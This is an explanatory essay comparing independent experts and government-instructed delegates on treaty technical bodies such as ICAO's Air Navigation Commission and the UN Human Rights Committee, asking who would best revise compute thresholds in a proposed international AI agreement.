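# Independent experts and instructed state representatives on treaty technical bodies

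## Two kinds of seat on a treaty's technical body

Many treaties contain numbers and lists that go out of date, such as lists of the chemicals that states must ban or the instruments that an airliner must carry. States seldom reopen the treaty to update them. Instead, a technical body, a standing group that studies the evidence, recommends changes, and a deciding body, made up of state representatives, adopts, changes or rejects the recommendations. Treaties differ in who sits on the technical body. Under some, the members are experts whom states nominate but who are supposed to judge for themselves. Under others, they are delegates who vote as their governments instruct.

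The difference would matter a good deal in a treaty on artificial intelligence. If states agreed to limit the computation a developer may use to train an AI model, and the limit had to change every year or two, they would have to decide whether independent experts or delegates under instruction should change it.

### Why the limit would need revisers

Engineers measure the size of a training run, the process that produces an AI model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the chips perform. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule bans, monitors or regulates the run. Thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate a run's computation before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research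 Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, proposes banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring declaration, approval and monitoring from 10²² upward. (It estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times the upper figure.) Such thresholds become outdated because of algorithmic efficiency gains, which reduce the computation needed for a given capability each year. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that the requirement falls about threefold a year, and adds that newer data suggest a faster decline. At the threefold rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty is signed would take about a ninth of that two years later, and less than 10²², the lower limit for monitoring, after a little over four years. The draft agreement also restricts research into better algorithms, which would slow the decline if the restriction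 held.

A committee would not be needed if the computation thresholds were simply divided by three each year, but nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system takes, and MIRI offers its own thresholds as a best guess. Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate training computation to a model's prediction error, but they assume fixed algorithms and data, and prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do in the world. The people revising the thresholds would have to use judgment on thin evidence, and their decisions would affect some governments' large AI companies.

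### Three kinds of member

A member who serves in a personal capacity takes no instructions and does not represent any state. The Air Navigation Commission, which recommends technical standards at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), has nineteen such members. States nominate them, the ICAO Council appoints them, and they are supposed to act independently. The same principle applies to the UN treaty committees, whose elected experts monitor how states carry out human rights treaties.

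A government-designated expert, a specialist whom a government places directly on a body, is harder to classify. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, for example, recommends which substances to add to the lists of the Stockholm Convention, a treaty against long-lived toxic chemicals. The committee's founding decision of 2005, *Establishment of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, divides its 31 seats among five regions. The Conference of the Parties, the treaty's deciding body, chooses which governments may fill them. Each of those governments designates one expert in chemical assessment or management, and the Conference confirms the appointment. The Convention's *POPRC Members* page gives the same composition today.

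Such an expert may well stay on a ministry's payroll. The founding decision requires a signed declaration of interests, but it neither forbids a government to instruct the person it designated nor makes that person the government's spokesman.

The role of an instructed delegate does not have this ambiguity. The seats on ICAO's Council belong to 36 states, and each state sends a representative to speak and vote for it, so a delegate who ignored instructions would be doing the job badly.

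None of these people belongs to the secretariat, the organization's own salaried staff. ICAO lists its Secretary General and bureaus separately from the Council and the Commission. Under the Stockholm Convention, the secretariat passes on the names of designated experts and prepares the committee's agenda in consultation with its officers. This gives the staff some influence over what the committee discusses, but they do not vote on its recommendations.

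### Five channels of pressure

A state can reach a member's judgment, or the result of it, through five channels.

1. Selection. The nominating state picks someone who already sees the matter its way, or other states turn down someone who does not. Nobody has to lean on the member afterwards.
2. Livelihood. The state pays the member, employs the member, or controls the member's next job. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, gives the case of European Commissioners, whom the Treaty of Rome obliged to be completely independent. Many are politicians who will return to careers at home, and he thinks this often makes national pressure difficult to withstand.
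3. Direct instruction. The government tells the member what to say and how to vote. This is the normal condition of an instructed delegate and a breach of duty for anyone who serves in a personal capacity.
4. The prospect of reappointment. A member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever can grant or block it.
5. The deciding body's power to override the result. The Stockholm committee recommends that states list a chemical, and the Conference of the Parties decides. An override leaves the member's judgment alone and changes the outcome, though a member who foresees one may trim the recommendation to what will pass.

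A personal-capacity clause alone prevents only direct instruction. Other rules have to deal with the other forms of pressure, and they tend to shift the pressure elsewhere. *How Treaty Body members are nominated and elected*, a training text from the International Service for Human Rights, explains that members of UN treaty committees receive an allowance for attending meetings but no pay. States therefore cannot threaten a committee salary, but members have to earn a living elsewhere, and their employer may be a state. Term limits work in a similar way. Experts on the Stockholm committee may serve no more than two consecutive four-year terms, while most UN treaty committees set no limit on re-election. A strict limit removes the hope of another term, but it also means the member needs a new job sooner. States can still override the body as long as it only makes recommendations.

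### Agents and trustees

Political scientists have argued over how much the open channels matter, mainly in the context of international courts and European regulators. One camp starts from principal–agent theory, which treats any grant of authority as a contract. The principal (here, the states acting together) gives a task to an agent and can discipline it by declining to renew an appointment, cutting a budget or rewriting a mandate. Karen Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, calls these powers recontracting. An agent will stray to some extent, because it knows more about its own work than the principal does. According to the theory, recontracting limits this straying, often without the principal having to use it, because a sensible agent anticipates the sanction.

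On that view, it seems odd for a government to appoint somebody it cannot control. Majone's explanation is that doing so makes the government's promises more credible. A democratic government cannot bind its successor, so others have reason to doubt its promises. Coercion can make up for some of that doubt at home but not abroad. Agreements between governments are also hard to trust when they leave much to the discretion of national officials, because the other parties cannot easily tell whether those officials use it properly. In Majone's example, a national regulator who alone decides how strictly to enforce a heavy pollution fine will be tempted to spare domestic firms. His remedy is to give the discretion to a body outside national control. The same argument applies to a compute threshold, since a government that revised the number to suit its own developers would invite the same suspicion.

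According to Alter, Majone's later work distinguishes delegation for credibility from delegation for efficiency, where the principal wants a faithful helper and writes the contract to keep control. A principal seeking credibility does best to choose someone whose values visibly differ from its own, and then not interfere.

Alter calls the person whom states appoint for credibility a trustee. By her definition, states select a trustee for a personal or professional reputation and grant the trustee authority to make meaningful decisions according to the trustee's own best judgment or professional criteria, and the trustee acts on behalf of a beneficiary other than the principal. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, draw a similar line between "instrumental agents" and "discretionary authorities". The distinction changes what counts as misconduct.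 An agent fails by departing from the principal's wishes, but a trustee can defend doing so by arguing that the decision was within the powers of the office and served the purpose for which states created it.

Alter treats the two types as ends of a continuum, and a nominated technical expert probably belongs somewhere in the middle. An Air Navigation commissioner has the professional standing and also a beneficiary, since ICAO expects commissioners to serve the whole international civil aviation community. But the Commission only makes recommendations, which the Council decides whether to adopt, while the courts in Alter's study issue binding rulings. Her argument applies to technical bodies only in a weakened form, because states that dislike a recommendation can decline to adopt it without sanctioning anybody.

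The theories still predict different things about the person in the seat. If the expert is an agent, his or her positions should lean towards the wishes of whoever controls the next appointment. A treaty's drafters can set the conditions for control that Alter draws from the theory: others can readily see whether the member is straying, the term is short, and replacing the member takes little agreement among states. Paul Stephan, a legal scholar whom she quotes, argues that judges who know states can replace them have an incentive not to upset the countries that nominate them, and that if a judge strays anyway, the nominating state can send a "sounder" candidate next time. On this view, open overrides should be rare, because the expert will already have adjusted his or her positions.

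If the expert is a trustee, the pressure should come at a different time and in a different form. States will contest the appointment, because that is when they have leverage. Later threats should achieve little, because a disgruntled state has to persuade other states to join in the punishment, and a professional whose standing rests on sound judgment may accept punishment rather than be seen to give in. So states will argue instead, appealing to the mandate and to the expert's own professional standards. When they lose, they will try to discredit the finding before a wider audience or take the next dispute to a different forum. The Stockholm Convention provides material for such arguments, because the committee must attach its reasons and any dissenting views to a recommendation to list a chemical, and must publish its reports. But publication also lets a government check how its expert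 behaved.

Evidence from the World Trade Organization (WTO) fits poorly with the more hopeful version of the trustee view. The Appellate Body, a tribunal of seven members that hears appeals in trade disputes, looks as much like a panel of trustees as any body does. In *Agents, trustees, and international courts*, Elsig and Pollack (2012) tested principal–agent hypotheses about how states choose its members. In an earlier version, excerpted in the blog entry *The Politicization of the Appellate Body Nomination Process* (2011), they call the selection "deeply politicized" and describe states screening candidates closely for their views on particular issues. Alter could accept this, since she expects politics at the appointment stage, but politics at reappointment is harder to reconcile with her view. In *Independence at the Top of the Triangle*, Hillman (2017) recounts how the United States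 blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, the member from Korea, in 2016.

Alter had argued in an earlier chapter, *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power* (2006), that states get little leverage from their power over appointments, because each state chooses its own nominee, no state controls the whole bench, and each judge has only one vote among several. The argument holds where punishing a member takes joint action by many states, but it fails where reappointment needs every state's consent, as at the WTO, because one state can then block it. The state that ended Chang's tenure was not his own. An expert who hopes for a second term under such a rule has to worry about every state with a veto, and perhaps least about the nominating state.

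Franchino (2002) found similar evidence in a more general test. The study examined 601 provisions of European secondary legislation, sorted the grants of power to the European Commission by motive (efficiency or credibility), and compared the statutory constraints attached to them. Constraints were generally more associated with the credibility-based grants, although these should carry fewer constraints if governments that want credibility give up control. The Commission is an executive, not a panel of nominated specialists, so the result applies only loosely here, but it suggests that states can want the reputation of an independent body and still keep some control over it.

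Alter's chief complaint about principal–agent theory is that no finding could refute it. Scholars who use the theory have called the European Court of Justice both dependent, because its judges need reappointment after fairly short terms, and relatively autonomous, because changing European rules requires the unanimous support of states. Studies of technical experts face the same difficulty. When an expert sides with the home government, the expert may have given in to pressure, the government may have chosen someone who honestly agreed with it, or the evidence may have supported its position.

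The two theories predict different behavior in a member's last permitted term. An expert in a second consecutive term on the Stockholm committee cannot be immediately reappointed. If hope of reappointment had been shaping the expert's positions, they should now move away from the home government's, whereas positions based on professional judgment should change little. Even this comparison would miss the effect of selection, which took place before the expert's first meeting, and a job waiting at the ministry would make the result even harder to interpret.

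## How ICAO's Air Navigation Commission works

Since 1949, a commission of nominated experts has been at the center of technical work at ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, leaves most technical detail to annexes, which now number nineteen and cover subjects such as pilots' licenses, runways and radio equipment. The Air Navigation Commission is responsible for seventeen of them. The annexes contain standards, which states are to apply uniformly, and recommended practices, which are closer to advice. In ICAO's *Special 200th Session Commemorative Review* (2015), the Commission's president at the time put the number of standards and recommended practices produced so far at over 12,000. This long record should help show how much experts' independence matters when their recommendations have to pass through governments.

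### From a panel to an annex

Article 37 of the Convention lists licensing among the subjects on which ICAO adopts standards, and Annex 1 covers the licensing of pilots, air traffic controllers and other personnel. Drafting a change to Annex 1 usually starts in a panel, a group of specialists that the Commission sets up for one field. *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, a guide by the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA), lists a panel for training and licensing. The Commission writes each panel's terms of reference and decides its membership, considering expertise and geographical balance. States and industry provide the specialists, and ICAO's secretariat provides a secretary. At the first meeting of the Accident Investigation Panel, in April 2015, investigators from sixteen states and five international organizations divided the work among eleven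 groups.

It is hard to say whom a panel member speaks for. ICAO, whose rulebook for panels is the *Directives for Panels of the Air Navigation Commission* (2024), describes the members as qualified experts. But Article 57 of the Convention, which provides for technical subcommissions, allows any contracting state to "be represented" on them. CANSO (2020), the trade body of the organizations that run air traffic control, also tells its members that they can use panel work to "represent the views of the industry" when global standards are under discussion. The ambiguity dates back to at least 1949. Sheffy (1957), in a McGill University law thesis titled *The Air Navigation Commission of the International Civil Aviation Organization*, quotes an ICAO document from that year about the meetings of national experts that then did most of the drafting. According to the document, national views might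 come up at these meetings, but members would preferably speak purely as experts.

The panel's draft goes to the Commission for a preliminary review. According to ICAO, none of the nineteen people who conduct it represents a state. They also need not be specialists in licensing. In 1948 a member of the Council said it wanted people of high scientific culture who had practical experience of air navigation but no single specialty. Sheffy thought this sensible, because a commissioner's job was to understand and criticize the specialists' conclusions.

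States and eight industry organizations also send observers to the Commission's meetings. The organizations include those representing airlines, airline pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft manufacturers. These observers may well be acting under instructions. For example, the terms of reference in *Liaison Officer to ICAO Air Navigation Commission (ANC)*, from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, put its observer under the direction of one of the federation's vice-presidents.

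After the preliminary review, ICAO sends the draft to member states and international organizations in a State Letter and asks for comments. Governments reply in their official capacity. The Commission then considers the replies in a final review, amends the draft if it sees fit, and sends a recommendation to the Council.

The instructed delegates on the Council then make the decision. Article 54 obliges the Council to consider the Commission's recommendations on the annexes, and Article 90 requires the votes of two-thirds of the Council to adopt an amendment. ATC News' *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (2026) reports that the Assembly of all member states filled four new Council seats in November 2026. This raised the total from 36 to 40, so an amendment now needs 27 votes.

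By this stage the instructions can be very detailed. For the Council's 219th session, the European Union, which has no seat, drew up a position for others to take on its behalf on Amendment 176 to Annex 1. It supported the amendment but wanted to delete references to particular flight simulators from the syllabus for one pilot's license, and it supplied its own definition of a powered-lift aircraft. Defining a type of aircraft is a job for panels and commissioners, but here a group of governments was still doing it at the last step.

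After the Council adopts an amendment, Article 90 requires it to be sent to every contracting state. It takes effect after three months, or later if the Council so decides, unless a majority of the states, currently 97 of 193, register their disapproval before then. No parliament has to ratify it. Article 38 also allows an individual state to depart from a standard. If the state finds the standard impracticable, or thinks it necessary to keep a different rule, it notifies ICAO of the difference, and the Council informs the other states. For an amendment, the state must give notice within sixty days of adoption.

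Only the Commission's step of the procedure is supposed to be free of national representation, and governments have their say both before and after it. A government that objects to a draft can say so in its reply to the State Letter, send its delegate to argue in the Council, and file a difference if it loses, so it has little reason to pressure a commissioner as well. If the Commission has a good reputation for independence, part of the reason may be that the rest of the procedure gives governments easier ways to get what they want. Experts working under a treaty without the right to file differences would face more pressure.

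### What Article 56 requires

Article 56 of the Convention governs the Commission's composition. The Council must invite every contracting state to nominate candidates, and it appoints the members from those nominated. It also appoints the Commission's president. Members must have "suitable qualifications and experience in the science and practice of aeronautics". The article sets no other condition for membership, and it does not require members to be independent, forbid them to take instructions or deal with their pay.

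The Chicago Convention neither bars members of the Air Navigation Commission from taking instructions nor makes them delegates of states. Its drafters could have done either, as other articles show. Article 59 forbids the President of the Council, the Secretary General and the organization's personnel to seek or receive outside instructions, and commits states not to try to influence their own nationals among them. Article 54 has the Council choose the members of another body, the Air Transport Committee, from among its own representatives, so they clearly speak for their states.

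According to ICAO's current page on the Commission, commissioners "do not represent the interest of any particular State or Region". The 2015 review used slightly more careful wording, that they "are expected to act in their expert capacity". Neither text cites a provision that would make this a duty.

Below the treaty, the Commission is governed by Appendix D of ICAO's *Rules of Procedure for the Council* (2022), which covers the appointment of its members, alternates and president, and by its own rules of procedure. The Council controls both. When Sheffy wrote, the Council could suspend or amend the Commission's rules at any time, could rewrite its terms of reference, and had to approve its agenda. In his view, it could not take away the functions that the Convention assigns to the Commission. But the Convention does not give the Commission independence. Any guarantee of independence in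 the lower rules would depend on the continued agreement of the delegates whom the Commission advises, so a commissioner who antagonized most of the Council could not count on it.

### Individuals or representatives?

Before the Commission, from 1945 to 1949, ICAO and its provisional predecessor had an Air Navigation Committee. Any member state could appoint a representative to it, and it normally had eighteen members. Everyone accepted that they were national representatives, and they did not have to know anything about aeronautics.

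According to Sheffy, this Committee's formal task was to study and recommend technical rules, but its members were not able to judge the specialists' drafts. They knew this and described their own powers as "rarely creative", which Sheffy calls a "justified under-confidence". In practice they coordinated the work of different groups, tried to reconcile national views and, when they could not, sent the item back for further study.

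The evidence does not show that the Committee failed because its members were delegates, so its failure is not clear support for independent experts. Sheffy blames the members' lack of technical qualifications first, and then their number and an unfiltered agenda. The Commission that replaced the Committee differed in all these respects at once. Eighteen well-qualified delegates might have done much better than eighteen unqualified ones.

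Some members of the Council wanted to keep the old Committee, whole or revised, and in 1948 the Council put a compromise before the Assembly alongside the Commission that the Convention called for. The Assembly chose the Commission. In April of that year, before the Commission existed, the President of the Council described its designers' intentions as he remembered them. A minority at the Chicago conference had hoped for a fully international commission whose members were paid by ICAO. The majority thought the body could be international even if the nominating states paid its members. As he understood it, nobody had expected members to act in a purely international capacity. They would have "a dual responsibility", to the state that nominated them and to the whole group of states whose Council had elected them.

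The President's account does not fit easily with ICAO's present description. He was speaking from memory about views that had not been unanimous, and later practice can change what an office is. Still, his account fits the text of Article 56 better than strict independence does, since it would explain why the drafters left out the ban on instructions that they wrote for the staff.

In 1950 and 1951, when the Commission was already at work, the Council argued about whether commissioners represented their states. One view was that states only submitted names, and the Council then appointed the nominees as qualified individuals who no longer represented anybody. The other view, which Sheffy says was "apparently" held by the representative of the United States, was that commissioners did represent their states. The Council had not settled the dispute by 1957, and Sheffy lists a commissioner's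 status among the points that were still unclear.

Sheffy thought it difficult to expect commissioners to detach themselves from national interests, but he found that they rarely acted as national representatives and had developed a "commendable spirit of international cooperation". There is reason to question this judgment, because he does not support it with votes or incidents, worked almost entirely from ICAO's documents, and thanks several of its senior officials for their help.

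He also reports that the Commission chose to limit its use of the decision-making powers the Council had delegated to it. It would pass a subject to the Council if it was controversial or if states and commissioners were divided over it. The Commission also agreed that it should not have powers to impose obligations on states. This practice makes the good behavior less surprising, because commissioners who hand over divisive questions will seldom be seen fighting for their governments, whatever their loyalties. And on many aviation matters, such as radio procedure, almost everybody gains from having the same rule, so a commissioner can serve both the home state and the international community.

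### Whose nominees get the seats

Selection was the earliest channel of pressure, and it was crudest in the Commission's first years. In 1948 the Assembly told the Council to appoint commissioners from among the nominees of states that sat on the Council. The Council invited every contracting state to nominate, as Article 56 required, but also drew their attention to the Assembly's resolution, in effect telling most of them that their nominees had no chance.

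Sheffy, writing as a lawyer, considered this illegal. Article 56 allows the Council to choose between nominees, but he read it as permitting a choice based only on their qualifications and experience. He therefore held that the first appointments were void and the Commission was improperly constituted. The states that benefited from the practice filled only nine of the twelve seats at the time. A later Assembly dropped the restriction and told the Council not to discourage nominations from other states. But the Commission was still short of members in 1956, when the Assembly again urged states outside the Council to nominate people and asked for a wider geographical spread.

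The restriction ended about three-quarters of a century ago, but the present membership looks much as if it were still in force. ICAO's list of 1 October 2026 names nineteen commissioners and their nominators. Single states nominated seventeen of them, a group of eight states that includes Austria and Switzerland nominated one, and a group of seven Nordic and Baltic states nominated the other. Only about a fifth of ICAO's members sit on the Council, but according to ATC News's list of the 40 Council states, seventeen of the nineteen commissioners were nominated by a Council state or by a group that includes one. The exceptions are the nominees of Côte d'Ivoire and the Russian Federation.

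This need not mean that the Council favors its own members' nominees. Article 50 of the Convention directs the Assembly to give Council seats to, among others, the states of chief importance in air transport. Those states have large aviation authorities with many qualified people, and they can afford to send someone to Montréal. Whatever the cause, 17 of the 40 governments that vote on the Commission's recommendations had a part in nominating one of its sitting members.

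Russia's case is unusual because it has been off the Council for several years, yet its nominee, Sergey Nabokov, was on the Commission's list in October. In *РФ відмовилася від балотування до Ради ІСАО*, a November 2026 Interfax-Ukraine report, Ukraine's infrastructure ministry credits joint pressure from Ukraine, the United States and European partners with keeping Russia from standing for one of the new Council seats. Perhaps other governments do accept that a commissioner is separate from the state that nominated him. They may also think the Commission is not important enough to contest, or be waiting for Nabokov's term to end.

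### Terms and pay

The Council appoints commissioners for three years and the Commission's president for one. Commissioners can evidently serve more than one term, or leave and return. An Ismael Pacheco appears in ICAO's 2015 group photograph of the Commission, and Ismael Pacheco Serrano, presumably the same man, was its First Vice-President and Spain's nominee in October 2026. Commissioners who want another term need their home state to nominate them again and the Council to agree, which gives both some influence over them.

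Pay may matter more. ICAO's description of the Commission covers nomination, appointment and length of term, but not who pays the members, whether they work from their countries' missions in Montréal, or whether a state can withdraw its nominee. The Commission typically holds three nine-week sessions a year, each with a three-week recess, so it meets for 18 weeks spread over 27. Few people could combine that with an unrelated job, so somebody has to cover their salary. If the arrangement that the Council's President described in 1948 has survived, the nominating state pays, and a commissioner's independence depends on that state choosing not to use its position as employer to influence them.

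### From nineteen seats to twenty-one

The Commission has grown slowly because the Convention sets the number of seats, and states have to ratify any change to it. The Assembly voted in 1971 to go from twelve members to fifteen, and the change took effect in 1974. The increase to nineteen took from 1989 to 2005. States signed the protocol for twenty-one members in October 2016, and it came into force on 12 June 2026, when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify. Verdragenbank's *Protocol relating to an amendment to Article 56*, the entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, does not list the United States, China or Russia among the parties, although each of them has a nominee on the Commission. The technical rules are easier to change, since an amendment to an annex can take effect three months after the Council submits it to states.

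A second protocol enlarged the Council at the same time, and ICAO announced the two together. The Council's President, Toshiyuki Onuma, welcomed "broader representation of States and their priorities" on both bodies. That describes the purpose of the new Council seats, but it contradicts ICAO's own account of the Commission, in which members do not represent the interest of any state. The statement is weak evidence, since it is one sentence in a press release about both bodies and not a legal position. But it is close to what the President in 1948 remembered of the drafters' intentions, and it suggests that the idea of commissioners as partly national representatives never entirely disappeared.

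In June ICAO left it to the Council to consider appointing the two additional commissioners. ICAO's list of 1 October 2026 still had nineteen names, so both seats appear to have been unfilled at that date.

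## How states nominate and elect independent experts

The Chicago Convention leaves open whom an air navigation commissioner serves, but Article 28 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides that the eighteen members of the Human Rights Committee "shall serve in their personal capacity". The Committee reviews the reports that states must submit on how they respect the covenant, considers complaints from individuals against states that accept that procedure, and publishes general comments explaining how it interprets the treaty. It is one of ten such UN treaty committees. Governments choose the members who will judge their conduct, and the personal-capacity requirement applies only after that choice.

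### What the covenant asks of a candidate

Article 28 requires members to have high moral character and recognized competence in human rights, and says it is useful for some to have legal experience. It does not exclude serving diplomats, ministers or civil servants. Under Article 29, a state may nominate up to two of its own nationals. The states parties then vote by secret ballot, and a candidate needs an absolute majority of those present and voting to win. No two members may have the same nationality, and states are supposed to consider geographical balance and the variety of the world's legal systems. Terms last four years, and half the seats come up for election every two years. Only the voting states are responsible for checking whether a nominee is competent or independent.

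The covenant also does not tell a government how to find its nominee. In *When states elect the experts*, a Maastricht University blog post about her own research, Valentina Carraro writes that the United Kingdom advertises the position in major newspapers, while other countries are less open about their choice. She says the vague rules sometimes lead to the appointment of people with close ties to a government.

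A state's choice of nominee matters so much because few nominees compete for each seat. A United Nations record of the 2018 election lists 18 candidates for nine seats. There were 17 in 2022 and 16 in both 2024 and 2026, so a nominee had at least an even chance of winning. GQUAL, a group that campaigns for more women on international bodies, examines the effect on the 2026 election in *Promoting Transparency, Independence, Gender and Geographical Balance* (2026). States had nominated seven women and nine men. Only two women were staying on the Committee, so it could have reached parity only if all seven female nominees had won. GQUAL concludes that elections alone cannot produce parity. The same reasoning applies to independence, since states cannot elect an independent-minded expert whom no government has nominated.

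A government that wants the right to free expression read narrowly can nominate one of its lawyers who has long argued for that reading. Once elected, the new member will interpret the covenant in good faith and in the way the government hoped, without any instructions from home.

### The campaign

A nominee's government usually does much of the campaigning. The Netherlands nominated Yvonne Donders, a law professor, in the fall of 2021, and the Amsterdam Center for International Law's *Professor Yvonne Donders nominated for UN Human Rights Committee* (2021) announced it almost eight months before the vote. According to van der Horst's *Yvonne Donders Elected to the UN Human Rights Committee* (2022), Donders held 70 bilateral talks with states, online and in New York. The foreign ministry and all the Dutch embassies worked for votes, and the Dutch mission to the UN spent months promoting her.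 The campaign also used a film and brochures. She came first, with 132 votes out of 168.

Japan campaigned in a similar way in 2026 for its sitting member, Koji Teraya. On 31 March a delegation from its foreign ministry met an economic counsellor and a political and cultural attaché from Tanzania's embassy in Japan, which took the request for support forward "in line with established procedures" (Embassy of Tanzania in Japan, 2026). The embassy's representatives may have passed on Teraya's record faithfully, but the two governments were discussing a vote, and either side may have had more than his qualifications in mind.

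Carraro reports that negotiations among states often influence the elections. In the simplest bargain, one government supports another's candidate in return for support for its own, in the same election or a different one. Such trades are easy to offer because each state can vote for as many candidates as there are seats, so a government that cares about only one or two candidates has seven or eight votes left to trade. The secret ballot makes these deals less reliable, because nobody can check that a partner kept its promise. Donders said that her side had thought her chances were good but that "you never know until the votes are counted".

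Governments often describe an expert's election as though the state had won the seat. When Mahjoub El Haiba was re-elected in 2024, MyJoyOnline reported, based on a foreign ministry statement, that Morocco had been re-elected "in the person of" El Haiba and that the result showed confidence in the kingdom. Ednews' *Representative of Uzbekistan elected to UN Human Rights Committee for first time* (2024) used "representative" for Akmal Saidov, who ran his country's National Center for Human Rights. Press offices like to claim credit, and this wording does not prove that either man took instructions. In 2026, by contrast, Uruguay's foreign ministry told the press that it had based Juan Miguel Petit's candidacy on technical competence, independence and impartiality, according to la diaria's *Juan Miguel Petit fue electo para integrar el Comité de Derechos Humanos*. But it also presented his election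 as a reflection of Uruguay's commitment to human rights.

Candidates rarely have to answer questions in public. GQUAL and two partner organizations invited all sixteen candidates of 2026 to an online discussion in May on topics including impartiality and the openness of national nominations, and nine took part.

### The election of June 2026

The states parties met in New York on 15 June 2026 to elect nine of the Human Rights Committee's eighteen members for the years 2027 to 2030. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Result of the election of the members of the Human Rights Committee* (2026) lists each candidate's votes from the 172 valid ballots. The candidates of Azerbaijan (131), the Netherlands (129), Japan (128), Senegal (115), Togo (111), Côte d'Ivoire and the Czech Republic (108 each), Guatemala (102) and Uruguay (101) won seats. Those of Lithuania (83), Brazil and Mali (81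 each), Burundi (67), Mexico (56), Panama (47) and Uganda (45) lost.

A majority was 87 votes, and enough candidates reached it to fill the seats in one round. Lithuania's candidate fell four votes short. The candidates received 1,493 votes in total, or 8.7 per ballot, so states used nearly all the votes they had, presumably including many for candidates they knew little about.

Competition depended heavily on region. According to GQUAL, Africa had six candidates and Latin America and the Caribbean had five, but Asia-Pacific and the group of Western European and other states had only one each, Teraya and Donders. Although the covenant sets no regional quotas, a state that wanted a balanced committee had little choice but to vote for both. Their high vote totals are therefore weaker evidence of their personal standing than they seem. Size and diplomatic weight did not guarantee a seat, since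 the candidates from Brazil and Mexico lost to those from Guatemala and Uruguay.

At least four of the nine winners were law professors: Donders, Teraya, Veronika Bílková and Azerbaijan's nominee, Fuad Zarbiyev. The Charles University Faculty of Law announced Bílková's election in *Professor Veronika Bílková Elected Member of the UN Human Rights Committee*. Petit was one of five directors of Uruguay's national human rights institution. Guatemala's Alfredo Ortega Franco had worked at both the Inter-American Commission and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, according to Infobae's *El guatemalteco Alfredo Ortega Franco es electo como experto independiente* (2026).

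Azerbaijan's nominee Zarbiyev teaches in Geneva, according to the news agency Trend, so his main job is outside his government's control. For other committees, the same government has nominated people with closer ties to it. Azerbaijan's Ministry of Labour and Social Protection of Population reports that Azad Taghizade, an adviser at a body under that ministry, won another term on the migrant workers committee with 55 of 57 votes, the highest total. Azerbaijan's State Committee for Family, Women and Children Affairs reports in *Representative of the Republic of Azerbaijan Re-elected as a Member* that Elgun Safarov, the country's expert on the committee on discrimination against women, received 133 votes. Three nominees are too few to prove much, and they ran in different elections against different rivals. Still, the voting states do not seem to have punished Azerbaijan for nominating an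 adviser from a ministry's agency.

### Who controls a second term

Article 32 allows members of the Human Rights Committee to be re-elected if a state renominates them. Since states may nominate only their own nationals, the home government in practice has a veto over re-election, unless the member has a second nationality. No other state has a veto, unlike at the World Trade Organization. A member who offends one powerful foreign government loses one of about 170 votes, but one who offends the home government may never reach the ballot, because that government can nominate someone else or nobody without explaining why.

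Only four of the nine states whose nominees won in 2022 fielded a candidate in 2026: Azerbaijan, Japan, the Netherlands and Senegal. The other five states' nationals, including an American and a Frenchwoman, therefore could not continue. Some may not have wanted to, and a change of nominee is not evidence of reprisal. The four states that ran again took the first four places. They seem to have had an incumbent's advantage, which may belong more to the state than to the person. Azerbaijan came first with Zarbiyev, although its winner in 2022 was Farid Ahmadov.

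Without a term limit, members can have an incentive to stay on good terms with their home ministry for as long as they serve on the committee. The incentive is stronger the more they want to keep the unsalaried post. An established professor could probably give up the post more easily than an official whose promotion depends on the same ministry.

### Who gets elected

In *Background information on enhancing and strengthening the expertise and independence* (2012), the UN secretariat sorted the 171 people then serving on the ten committees by current position. Academics were the largest group, with 49 members (28.7%), followed by 31 serving diplomats or government officials (18.1%) and 25 judges and lawyers. Another eleven members had retired from diplomacy or government, and three sat in parliaments. If these 14 are counted as close to the state along with the serving diplomats and officials,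 the total is 45 members, or about a quarter.

| Committee (2012) | Members | Serving diplomats or officials | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrant Workers | 14 | 8 (57%) | 2 (14%) |
| Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | 18 | 4 (22%) | 7 (39%) |
| Discrimination against Women | 23 | 5 (22%) | 7 (30%) |
| Enforced Disappearances | 10 | 2 (20%) | 1 (10%) |
| Racial Discrimination | 18 | 3 (17%) | 5 (28%) |
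| Rights of the Child | 18 | 3 (17%) | 5 (28%) |
| Human Rights Committee | 17 | 2 (12%) | 9 (53%) |
| Committee against Torture | 10 | 1 (10%) | 3 (30%) |
| Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture | 25 | 2 (8%) | 5 (20%) |
| Persons with Disabilities | 18 | 1 (6%) | 5 (28%) |
| All | 171 | 31 (18.1%) | 49 (28.7%) |

The share of seats held by officials varies widely between committees. Officials held more than half the seats on the migrant workers committee, and excluding that committee, their overall share falls to under 15%. A likely explanation is that different sets of states choose the members. Only about 45 states had joined the migrant workers convention, none of them from the Western group, compared with 167 for the civil and political rights covenant. The treaties' wording cannot explain the gap, because all of these bodies are supposed to consist of independent experts.

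Job titles are a crude measure of independence. A professor may depend on a state university or admire the government, and a retired ambassador may no longer care what the ministry thinks. When Donders won her first term, she sat on a human rights committee that advised the Dutch foreign ministry. Still, the count shows how many members returned to government jobs after each session.

### Do political elections produce dependent committees?

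Carraro (2019), in *Electing the Experts*, used a survey and 40 semi-structured interviews and found that the appointment process was highly political. The overall level of independent expertise on the committees was nevertheless "surprisingly high" given how members were appointed. Carraro therefore argues that researchers should study a committee as a group, because it may keep some independence from the states that elected it even if several of its members do not.

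Carraro's explanation is that the committees decide by consensus, which filters out individual members' less objective recommendations. Her example is Ahmed Fathalla, a former Egyptian ambassador who chaired the Human Rights Committee. In October 2018, as the Committee adopted General Comment 36 on the right to life, he declared that allowing abortion without a legal reason violated that right. His statement contradicted parts of the comment, and other members were outraged. Carraro thinks it reasonable to assume that the need for consensus had kept his view, probably a minority one, out of the comment.

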